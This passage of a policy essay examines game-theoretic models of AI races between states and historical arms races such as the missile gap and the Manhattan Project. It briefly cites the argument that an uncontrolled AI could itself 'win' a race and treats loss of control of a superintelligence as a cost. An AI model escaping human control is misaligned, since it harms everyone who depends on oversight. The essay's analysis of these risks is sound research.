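Laboratory experiments can show whether people respond to information as these models predict. In *An experimental study of bidding in contests of incomplete information*, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025) had people compete in groups of two or four by choosing how much effort to bid. In some groups, everyone had the same cost of effort and knew it. In others, the costs differed and everyone knew each other's. In the rest, people knew only their own cost. Someone with a low cost is like a state with a high capability, so the last two conditions resemble public and private information about capability.

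The theory predicts that hiding competitors' costs affects their bids differently when there are two competitors than when there are more. Participants' bids only partly matched the theory, which gives some reason to doubt that governments would follow the equilibria exactly. But the experiment measured effort, and bidding more risked only the participant's own money, whereas a state that cuts safety risks a disaster that also endangers its rival.

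The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han let players choose between safe and unsafe development, but it did not vary what they knew. Both players could always see each other's previous choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. They did not know when the race would end. It lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had made more progress when the race ended was certain to win the prize, so a careful player who was behind could not win by luck.

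## Who cuts corners: the leader, the state behind or two equals?

A state that is behind can wait until it understands the technology better instead of cutting safety at once, but its rival may win in the meantime. The 2013 model and the extension that adds luck leave out this choice, because they fix each state's capability and let it choose its safety level only once. When states can learn and wait, the danger depends on which state is behind, how far behind it is, and how much it minds losing.

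### When the state behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, both states see each other's level and then choose simultaneously whether to wait, deploy the strongest version they can build, or deploy a weaker version that they understand better and can therefore use more safely. A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster that hurts both sides, or achieve nothing. If the race continues, each state has some chance of moving up a level before the next period. At the third level, a state's deployments are safe and always work.

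If both states deploy, the stronger version gets the first chance to succeed. If the versions are equally strong, a coin toss decides which goes first. The payoffs match those of the 2013 model, so a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e* to a state with enmity *e*.

Suppose the leader is at the second level and the laggard at the first, and both learn so slowly that neither can count on mastering the technology in time. Their deployments have these results:

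| Version | Wins | Causes a disaster | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's strongest | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Leader's safer one | 38% | 2% | 60% |
| Laggard's only one | 30% | 10% | 60% |

If the laggard expects the leader to win safely, waiting is worth 1 − *e*. With *e* = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5 and a single deployment is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the laggard deploys. With *e* = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.8 and deploying is worth 0.78, so it waits. A laggard further behind, whose version wins 5 percent of the time and causes a disaster 10 percent of the time, waits even at *e* = 0.5.

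The laggard's gamble also changes what the leader does. If the laggard stayed out, the leader would use its safer version, and the race would end in disaster 5 percent of the time. If the laggard gambles and *e* = 0.5, the leader does better with its strongest version, which gets the first chance to win. Each period then has a 70 percent chance of ending the race, including a 15 percent chance of ending it in disaster, so the overall risk of disaster is 21 percent. If the laggard catches up, it can match its old performance with the safer version, so both states can use that version and the risk falls back to 5 percent.

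The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a capable laggard facing a bitter rival is the most dangerous competitor, and that the danger falls if the laggard catches up. When the laggard is weak or less hostile, catching up tends to raise the danger, because a second state starts to deploy AI.

Two states that knew they were equal took no precautions in the 2013 model. In Stafford and his co-authors' model, a deployment can fail, so equals have less to gain from haste. Even so, they may not be careful. With *e* = 0.5, both using their strongest versions is also an equilibrium, with a 20 percent risk of disaster, because each does worse by holding back alone. The paper concentrates on the least dangerous equilibrium, so its result is a best case for the safety of a close race.

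### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy riskier versions of it, an effect known as risk compensation. When the two equal states both use the safer version at *e* = 0.5, each expects a payoff of 0.713. A state that switched to its strongest version would expect 0.709, so neither switches.

If engineers reduce the strongest version's chance of causing a disaster from 10 to 9 percent, and its chance of winning rises to 41 percent, switching is worth 0.719 and both states switch. The strongest version ends the race in half of its uses, and 9 of every 50 such endings are disasters, so the improvement raises the risk for the whole race from 5 to 18 percent. The strongest version's chance of causing a disaster would have to fall below 2.5 percent to make the race safer than it was at the start.

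Bitter rivals may already be using the strongest versions of their AI systems, in which case any safety improvement reduces the danger. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between states that are only moderately hostile. Better target recognition, for example, could backfire if it persuaded commanders to stop requiring a person's approval for each strike. The model shows that risk compensation is possible, but not how often armed forces are close enough to the tipping point for a small improvement to trigger it.

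### When the leader pauses and the laggard does not

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the choice between a complete pause and a race at 85 percent safety also depends on who is ahead. The race is to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. At maximum enmity, a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and both sides lose *C* in a disaster, where *C* can be much larger than 1. Losing control of the AI can therefore be far worse than losing the race, which the 2013 model does not allow.

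Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both pause, and σ the technological uncertainty. At maximum enmity, a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if *C* is at least

(1 − *P*)(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))/0.15 − 1.

A similar formula gives the higher cost at which it pauses even though its rival races. With σ = 0.1 and a gap in capability of 0.2, the thresholds are:

| Position | Chance of winning if both pause | Pauses if the rival does | Pauses even if the rival races |
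|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 88% | at any cost | *C* of 1.4 or more |
| Equal | 50% | *C* of 1.6 or more | *C* of 8.9 or more |
| Laggard | 12% | *C* of 3.6 or more | *C* of 16.4 or more |

If a disaster is twice as bad as a victory is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader still wins 62 percent of the time, and the risk of disaster is about 6 percent. If a disaster is five times as bad, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard does better to pause too. At that same ratio, two equals would each pause if the other did and race if the other raced, so the outcome would depend on trust. Above a ratio of 16.4, even the laggard pauses whatever it expects its rival to do. Self-interest can therefore support a moratorium if governments think a disaster would be bad enough. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equals to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is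 then less sure to bring victory.

In both the moratorium model and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard has the strongest reason to cut corners, but the models differ on what happens when it is far behind. In the moratorium model, it does not give up, because its system can cause a disaster only if it wins, which rarely happens. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak system can cause a disaster even if the state loses, which discourages a state with little chance of success. The second assumption seems closer to war, in which both sides use what they have.

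The case for a moratorium also depends on what the states are racing for. A government might believe that losing control of a superintelligence would be several times worse than defeat. It is unlikely to think the same of a faulty drone or targeting program, so in the model it has less reason to pause work on such systems.

### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about large disasters. In Tan's model, two states can each deploy a powerful AI system. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if its system is safe, but both suffer equally if it is not.

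Suppose the prize is worth 60, deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and a disaster does 100 in damage to each state. The state that moves first expects 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30. The other expects −50, since it gets no prize and faces the same risk of disaster. Each therefore wants to move first, even though both expect a net loss. If a disaster did 200 in damage, the payoffs would be −80 and −100. Moving first would still be better by 20, because the expected damage is the same for both states and cancels out of the comparison.

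Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, a state wants to move first once the prize exceeds 20, but deployment is worth the expected loss only above 120. A worse disaster widens the region. If the loss from a disaster is 200, the upper limit rises to 220. In the original example, the region would disappear only if the loser received about 45 percent of the prize.

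A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry, and two rivals can both think this. If a state puts its own chance of deploying safely at 50 percent and its rival's at 40, deploying first seems to lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. This apparent benefit grows with the size of the disaster.

The disaster cancels out only because each state assumes that if it does not deploy, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −30. Tan argues that once a race is under way, it is natural for each state to expect its rival to deploy. That may be right for two governments that no longer trust each other to hold back, but the model assumes this distrust without explaining it.

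When holding back does reduce the danger, a higher risk can deter racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer. In one equilibrium, the leader holds back while the laggard hurries to catch up, which adds no danger because the laggard's system is still the weaker one. Both then advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

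Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety improves at half the maximum speed of development. If the rate of disaster from racing, measured on the model's scale, is below 0.5, the firms cannot both hold back permanently. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint can last. Above 1, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

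*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons to develop AI quickly: developers prefer to get rewards sooner, others bear part of the danger, and developers want to beat a competitor. Only the last depends on who is ahead, so knowing more about a rival's position would not remove the other two.

### Can rushing be a mistake even for the one who rushes?

People who think states are bound to race often describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, as in the one with two equal states, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, presents a treaty on autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to be careful as long as the other is.

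The researcher Katja Grace rejected the comparison with an arms race in Time's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023). She argued that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, in which case even the side that comes first would lose by rushing. She compared the race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, confident of doing so more carefully than someone else who might sprint. Tan's states hurry because they hold the same belief that they are more careful than their rivals.

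A small change to the game with two equal states shows when each side of this dispute is right. Suppose both states use their systems, and either system can cause a disaster. A careful system is still safe 90 percent of the time, a state that rushes alone still wins, and a rival's safe victory is still worth 0.2. Mutual care is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.49 to each state. The other payoffs depend on how safe a rushed system is:

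| Safety of a rushed system | Both careful | It rushes alone | Its rival rushes alone | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

At 70 percent, rushing is better for a state whatever its rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 40 percent, a state should do what it expects its rival to do. At 20 percent, care is better whatever the rival does, as Grace argues. The boundaries between these three cases are at 54 and 30 percent.

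Most rushed military systems probably would not cause a shared disaster more than half the time, so the prisoner's dilemma fits ordinary weapons better. Grace's reply is stronger for AI that its developers might not be able to control. Even then, a government acts on the danger it perceives. If it thinks a rushed system is 70 percent safe when the true figure is 20 percent, it will rush even though doing so is against its interests.

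The temptation to skip checks may also grow. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. Whoever deploys unchecked systems can then profit, even as the risks to everyone else build up.

### When competitors copy what works

Governments may copy what seems to work for others instead of calculating the best strategy. Evolutionary models study this by letting successful strategies spread through a population. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models competitors who start level. Each one always develops safely, always develops unsafely, or starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move. Unsafe development is faster, but it may cause a setback that wipes out the developer's gains.

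Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the race is short, so that the final prize matters most. When the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent, the group is better off if everyone is safe. But safe behaviour tends to spread only above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent. Between those figures, unsafe developers take over, although everyone would do better if all developed safely. Below 33 percent, the group gains from taking the risk. In a long race, the rewards earned along the way matter more than the final prize, and safe strategies can spread at lower risks.

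Safety also depends on how competitors are connected. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less unsafe development when a few competitors had far more connections than the rest. Arranging competitors in a regular grid made little difference. This suggests that influential states could spread good practice among many others, but it has little bearing on two great powers that watch mainly each other.

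Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Participants could also see their exact position in the race, whereas governments usually cannot see theirs.

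### When a state cannot tell where it stands

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does not model uncertainty about who is ahead. It suggests only that such uncertainty would make a moratorium easier to sustain. Its formulas support this in at least one case. With the same numbers as before, suppose a state thinks it equally likely that it is the leader, an equal or the laggard. It will pause if its rival does, provided the harm from a disaster is at least 1.0. The threshold is 1.6 for a state that knows it is level and 3.6 for one that knows it is behind. A state that races is most likely to win, and so to cause a disaster, if it is already ahead, which is when it least needs to race.

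A state that cannot tell who is ahead can raise the risk of disaster by assuming it is behind. Suppose the harm from a disaster is set at 2 and two states are equal. If both know they are equal, or if neither can tell who is ahead, both can pause and there is no risk. If one wrongly believes it is behind, it races, the other races too, and the risk rises to 15 percent. The same mistake by a state that is actually ahead raises the risk from 6 to 15 percent.

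This race is safer if the laggard makes the opposite mistake and thinks it is level. It then pauses alongside the leader, which cuts the risk from 6 percent to zero but also lowers the laggard's chance of winning from 38 to 12 percent. The model leaves out other dangers of overconfidence, such as the risk that a government that overrates its forces will start a war.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, both states always know each other's level, but its logic suggests another dangerous error, which is for a laggard to overestimate its chances. The distant laggard in the earlier example gives up because its system wins only 5 percent of the time. If it thought the figure was 30 percent, it would deploy, and two-thirds of the deployments that ended the race would cause a disaster.

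In both models, the most dangerous belief a state can hold is therefore that it is behind but still close enough to win by taking risks. This belief makes a leader or an equal give up safety it could have kept, and it encourages a state with almost no chance of winning to stay in the race.

Tan argues that uncertainty about a rival's progress is a main cause of haste, but does not work this into the formulas. A leader that could confirm its rival was years away would have time for safety work. But better intelligence could also cause haste, because a laggard that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

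## What happened when states wrongly believed a rival was close or ahead?

In 1960 many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to take a large lead in long-range missiles, and that the United States could still catch up if it hurried. They were wrong, because the Soviet Union had only four launchers for such missiles. In some of the models, no belief is more dangerous than a state's belief that it is behind but can still win. During the Second World War, American scientists had raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was never close to having one. Both mistakes made the United States build faster, but it is much harder to show that they made it neglect safety.

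### How error differs from ignorance

In the models, a state that cannot see its rival's strength still judges the odds correctly, so it does not consistently overestimate or underestimate its rival. A mistaken state errs consistently in one direction, and more information may not correct the error, because the state can interpret new facts to fit what it already believes.

Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that people tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. In an experiment he cites, participants looked at playing cards with the suit colours reversed. They took longer to recognise these cards and sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones at first. Governments usually have much worse evidence about each other, and some of it is meant to deceive them.

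Expectations can make a government too trusting or too suspicious, but Jervis thought suspicion was the more common error. Some officials see distrusting other states as their job. People who mean no harm also find it hard to believe that anyone fears them, so they mistake a frightened rival's reaction for aggression. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, added that threats attract more attention than cooperation. When Soviet troops left Finland after the Second World War, for example, few Americans drew any conclusion from it.

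Overestimating a rival can still be a reasonable policy, because underestimating one may do more harm. Suppose ignoring a real threat would do 100 units of harm and arming against an imaginary one would do 10. A government should then arm whenever it thinks the threat is more than 9 percent likely. Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, reasoned this way about the Soviet Union: if it was aggressive, America would need the weapons, and if it was not, America would only have wasted some money. Jervis cites this as an example of officials overlooking how threatening their own weapons look. If needless arming also provokes the rival and causes more accidents, raising the harm to 50 units, the government should arm only when it thinks the threat is more than 33 percent likely.

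Even defensive weapons can look like preparations for war, because a state that can shoot down its enemy's missiles has less to fear from attacking first. In the 1960s US intelligence could not tell whether a new Soviet system called Tallinn was for shooting down aircraft, missiles or both. According to the US State Department's history, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited Tallinn as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to build an American missile defence. Tallinn turned out to be weak. The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) summarises a speech in which Robert McNamara, then the US defense secretary, warned that the Soviet Union would react similarly, answering a heavy American missile defence with more missiles. The National Security Archive (2021) quotes him calling this competition an "insane road" that both countries were following.

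A wrong estimate does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. Jervis pointed out that Winston Churchill, like Neville Chamberlain, interpreted each of Hitler's moves to fit what he already believed. He also noted that a view later proved wrong may have had as much evidence behind it at the time as the correct one.

### The race against a German atomic bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. In 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial-scale effort to build a bomb, just as the United States was starting its own, the Manhattan Project. The Americans did not know about the German decision, and many of them continued to believe that Germany might be ahead.

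That same year the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Teller's colleagues calculated that air that hot would lose more energy as radiation than fusion would release, so the reaction would die out. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Teller privately urged the government to delay the bomb for more calculations and tests, and that the physicists remained worried until after the first test, Trinity, in July 1945.

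Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a choice of speed over safety, made partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got. They also report that scientists on the project cited Germany's chance of catching up as a reason to put performance first. This is good evidence that fear of Germany made the project hurry. But the ignition problem is a poor example of neglect, because the physicists took the danger seriously enough to do the calculation and got the right answer, though they still worried that they might have missed something.

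Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Einstein's later regret. He said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this remark as a letter to Roosevelt, but it appeared in Newsweek in 1947, two years after Roosevelt's death. The remark was about whether to build the bomb at all, not how carefully to build it.

The United States started its atomic bomb project because it wrongly believed that Germany was close to a bomb or ahead, and it discovered the mistake before its own bomb was ready. In November 1944 an intelligence mission called Alsos found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project soon afterwards because his reason for joining no longer applied. Nearly everyone else stayed. The project continued because Japan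 was still fighting, the government had already spent an enormous sum, and some officials expected the bomb to strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union.

Safety did lapse at the Trinity test. To keep it secret, the army did not warn people living nearby, and fallout drifted over some of them. Officials had also pushed to hold the test before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam, and it took place the day before the conference opened. Germany had already surrendered, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain either decision.

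### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. That June a CIA paper accepted his claim as fact, according to the agency's own history of the affair, *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

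A joint forecast that the US intelligence agencies approved in early 1960 was far too high:

| Middle of | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | US Air Force's forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

US intelligence agencies estimated the Soviet Union's existing missile force more accurately than its future one. In August 1960, most of them thought the Soviet Union had about ten ICBMs in place. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the supposed gap came from comparing the number of missiles the United States planned to have with a mistaken estimate of how many the Soviet Union would have.

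The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, so analysts made the reasonable but mistaken assumption that it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 also launched Soviet satellites, and in August 1959 a panel of outside experts considered whether some of the tests were for the space programme. The panel had expected 20 to 30 more tests by that July and counted only 15 by August, so it concluded that the Soviet Union was not in a hurry. It still expected a large force eventually.

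Each armed service's estimates of the threat tended to suit its own interests. The Air Force, which ran America's bombers and long-range missiles, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In August 1960 their forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes to that estimate supported the services' short-term interests. McNamara, who thought the Air Force had misread the data, insisted in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that it had acted in good faith. Both accounts may be right, since the Air Force could have sincerely believed estimates that also served its interests.

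Congress also made it harder to correct the mistake. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said there was no missile gap. He based this on new estimates of what the Soviet Union intended to build (the likely case) instead of what it could build (the worst case). Senators suspected a trick and questioned the CIA's director about why the "yardstick" had changed.

### How the gap closed

By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have launchers. They confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam, and classed four more as possible. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whom the Soviet Union could hardly have hidden. The Air Force replied that the United States was looking in too few places.

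The Air Force's argument had some merit, but it was weaker for a large force than for a small one. If photographs covered a fifth of the country and launch sites were scattered at random, the chance of missing a single site would be 80 percent, but the chance of missing all ten sites in a larger force would be only 11 percent. Finding nothing was therefore good evidence against a large programme, though not proof.

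The question stayed open because the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, which ended such flights over the country. That August a US satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory from space. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told them that the missile gap was a hoax, and that Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a huge programme that barely existed. Better pictures that summer showed new missile bases under construction.

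In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to 10 to 25 launchers (US State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The true number was still about four, compared with some 40 in the United States. The analysts now realised that the SS-6 was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. It needed extensive support equipment, and its very cold propellant could not stay in the missile for long, so the Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile.

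The Air Force still thought the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. According to the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), one reason was that the Air Force took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial missile force. Jervis wrote mostly about governments that overestimate a rival's hostility, but in this case the Air Force's belief in Soviet hostility helped raise its estimate of Soviet strength.

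### What the United States built

The missile gap helped to speed up the American programme, which did not slow down when the gap disappeared. In a written message to Congress in January 1961, quoted by the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, outgoing president Dwight Eisenhower called an earlier "bomber gap" a fiction and said he expected the missile gap to prove the same. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, became president that month and soon accelerated two missile programmes, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-based Polaris.

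By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons. McNamara estimated that 400 could destroy half of Soviet industry and kill over a third of the population. He thought security meant preparing for "a worst plausible case", and he acknowledged that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

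Nearly all of these missiles entered service after September 1961, when the government knew it was ahead. By then it feared a possible Soviet build-up rather than an existing one. Kennedy had also made campaign promises, and Congress and the Air Force were pressing for more missiles. The mistaken belief in a gap therefore explains the early hurry better than it explains the final size of the force.

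A larger arsenal is more dangerous even if nobody becomes less careful. Suppose each weapon has a one in 100,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such accident would be 4 percent with 400 weapons and 20 percent with 2,200. That increase comes from building more weapons, whereas neglecting safety would mean making each weapon, or the way crews handled it, more dangerous than it had to be.

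### Bombers in the air and faulty warheads

The strongest link between the missile gap and safety is in how the US operated its bombers. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1960 warned that by mid-1961 the larger of the forecast Soviet forces could probably wreck most of the bomber bases in its first salvo. One response was "airborne alert", which kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. The Air Force made this routine around 1961.

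Keeping bombers in the air risked crashes. In January 1961, one on airborne alert broke up over North Carolina and dropped the two bombs mentioned earlier. Another collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and a third crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. The last two accidents scattered plutonium, and the Air Force then ended the flights.

Fear of Soviet missiles was a main reason for these flights, so it is strongly linked to the accidents. The mistaken estimates are more weakly linked, because only the North Carolina accident happened while the government still believed in the gap. Palomares came more than four years, and Thule more than six, after US intelligence had concluded that the existing Soviet ICBMs were only a limited threat to American nuclear forces. The Soviet arsenal had grown by then, and the flights also served to show that the United States was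 ready to retaliate. The Air Force sacrificed safety by accepting a higher risk of accidents in return for protection against attack, not by skipping tests to finish sooner.

The warhead of the early Polaris missile had a faulty safety device. After Sputnik the Navy moved up the missile's schedule by several years, and the first submarine to carry it went on patrol in November 1960. The device was meant to prevent a nuclear explosion if an accident set off the warhead's conventional explosives. In the 1960s engineers discovered that it could jam, which would have left many of the warheads unable to explode.

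Haste after Sputnik probably contributed to the fault, but the United States had also suspended nuclear tests from late 1958 until September 1961, so the designers could not check the warhead with a full nuclear test. The link to the missile gap is therefore only moderate. The fault made the warhead less reliable in war rather than more likely to go off by accident, so fear of having too few weapons had helped to put weapons into service that might not have worked.

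### The R-16 disaster

The clearest neglect of safety was on the Soviet side. The R-16, the Soviet Union's second ICBM, was smaller than the first and could stay fuelled for longer. Its chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, and the commander of the missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, wanted to present Khrushchev with a successful launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that Yangel sent the first missile to the test range in September despite many unsolved technical problems, and that it had problems from the first day of testing.

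On 24 October, engineers were working on the fully fuelled missile when an upper-stage engine fired and the missile exploded. Around 100 people died, including Nedelin, who had been near its base. The investigating commission found that far more people had been on the pad than should have been, according to the article *Nedelin catastrophe*. Most of them should have been in bunkers.

Deadline pressure and disregard for safety are well documented here, but it is less clear how much rivalry with the United States contributed. The Soviet Union badly needed a missile that it could deploy in large numbers, and Khrushchev had already told the world that mass production was under way. But the deadline was a political anniversary, and Yangel was eager to show Khrushchev what his design bureau could do, so he might have taken the same risks without an American rival.

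A mistaken belief about who was ahead probably does not explain the disaster, because Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had. The disaster fits the idea that a state that knows it is behind will take risks to catch up, not the idea that uncertainty was to blame. Better information about American missiles would have confirmed that the Soviet Union was behind and might have increased the pressure.

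The Soviet government hid the accident and announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash, though The Space Review notes that the CIA had no evidence of one that day. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the authorities told the victims' families to keep quiet and that no detailed account appeared until the late 1980s. American analysts had noticed an unusual number of aircraft flying to the test range and a three-month halt in launches, and worked out much of the rest over the following months. They concluded that the exploded missile was a new type, which weakened their assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely and helped them see that the Soviets were behind.

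### Can talk of a race cause the rush it describes?

Scharre warns in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that belief in an AI arms race can lead states to cut corners on testing, and so advises them to stop announcing one. He adds that organisations under pressure may come to misjudge the risks they are taking, which some scholars see as a cause of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jervis described how a security dilemma gets worse when neither side sees that the other is acting out of fear, so that both can end up with the hostile opponent they imagined.

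CIA analysts accepted Khrushchev's claim that Soviet missiles were in mass production, which shows that boasts can change a rival's estimates. But his boasts followed real missile tests and two satellite launches, and American alarm had begun more than a year before his 1959 speech. Nobody can tell how much the United States would have built if he had kept quiet. The boasts did not help the Soviet Union, which soon faced a much larger American force.

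The Soviet arsenal then grew quickly too. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected that it would reach between 600 and 700 launchers in the 1968 fiscal year. The American build-up that followed the false belief in a Soviet lead probably did not cause the Soviet one, though it may have made it larger or faster. In September 1961, before most of the American missiles existed, US analysts already believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. Penkovsky had also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

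Talk of a race had at least as much effect at home as abroad. Senators and Air Force generals used the supposed missile gap to demand more weapons, and those who had campaigned on it found it awkward to admit the error. When McNamara told reporters in early 1961 that there was no gap, opponents called on him and Kennedy to resign, claiming that Kennedy had won the election on false premises.

These cases support only part of Scharre's warning. Belief in a race led the United States to build faster, and to keep building after it learned the truth. It also led the Air Force to accept more danger in how it operated its bombers. There is much less evidence that it led anyone to skip tests. The best example of skipped tests, the R-16 missile, comes from the Soviet Union, which correctly believed it was behind.

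People still invoke these races as models. In 2024, a US congressional commission quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at any intellectual task. The original Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, which gave up trying to build a bomb in 1942.

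## Do other arms races fit the pattern, and does AI resemble them?

In both the missile gap and the race against a German bomb, the United States overestimated its rival. Other races can show what happens when the gap is real, or when both sides can see it. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four races, which they sort by how far the laggard was behind a capable leader and whether the gap was visible:

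| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap hidden** | Low risk (South Africa's nuclear bomb) | High risk (the missile race) |
| **Gap visible** | High risk (the space race) | Low risk (states that accepted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states. Its other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and in return get help with civilian nuclear technology.

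The right-hand column rests on the idea that a weak state gambles when it cannot see how strong its rival is but takes care once it sees that it has no chance, which the model does not always support. When luck plays a part and enmity is at its maximum, a laggard that can see it is far behind takes less care than an equal would. In the earlier example with decisiveness at 6, the laggard was 22 percent safe and two equals were 33 percent safe, though the overall danger was lower with the laggard because it usually lost. With less enmity, the laggard can be more careful than an equal, as the table implies. At *e* = 0.5 and *m* = 10, the same formulas give 60 percent safety for a hopeless laggard and 40 percent for two equals.

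"Risk" also means different things in the four cases. In the missile race it mostly means building missiles quickly, which the United States did while it was actually ahead. That race fits its place in the table only if it is classified by what Americans believed about who was ahead.

### The space race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up after Sputnik. That December a Vanguard rocket exploded on the launch pad in its first test with all three stages live. The United States put a satellite into orbit in January 1958 using a different rocket.

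A visible rival clearly made the Americans hurry, but nobody was hurt, so the episode is weak evidence about safety. The deaths of 1967 are better evidence. In January, three American astronauts died in a fire during a ground test of the Apollo 1 capsule. Engineers had filled the cabin with pure oxygen under pressure, and the hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not force it open. In April, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. Soviet managers had not flown a crew for two years, and they went ahead with the flight even though all the earlier uncrewed tests of the spacecraft had gone wrong.

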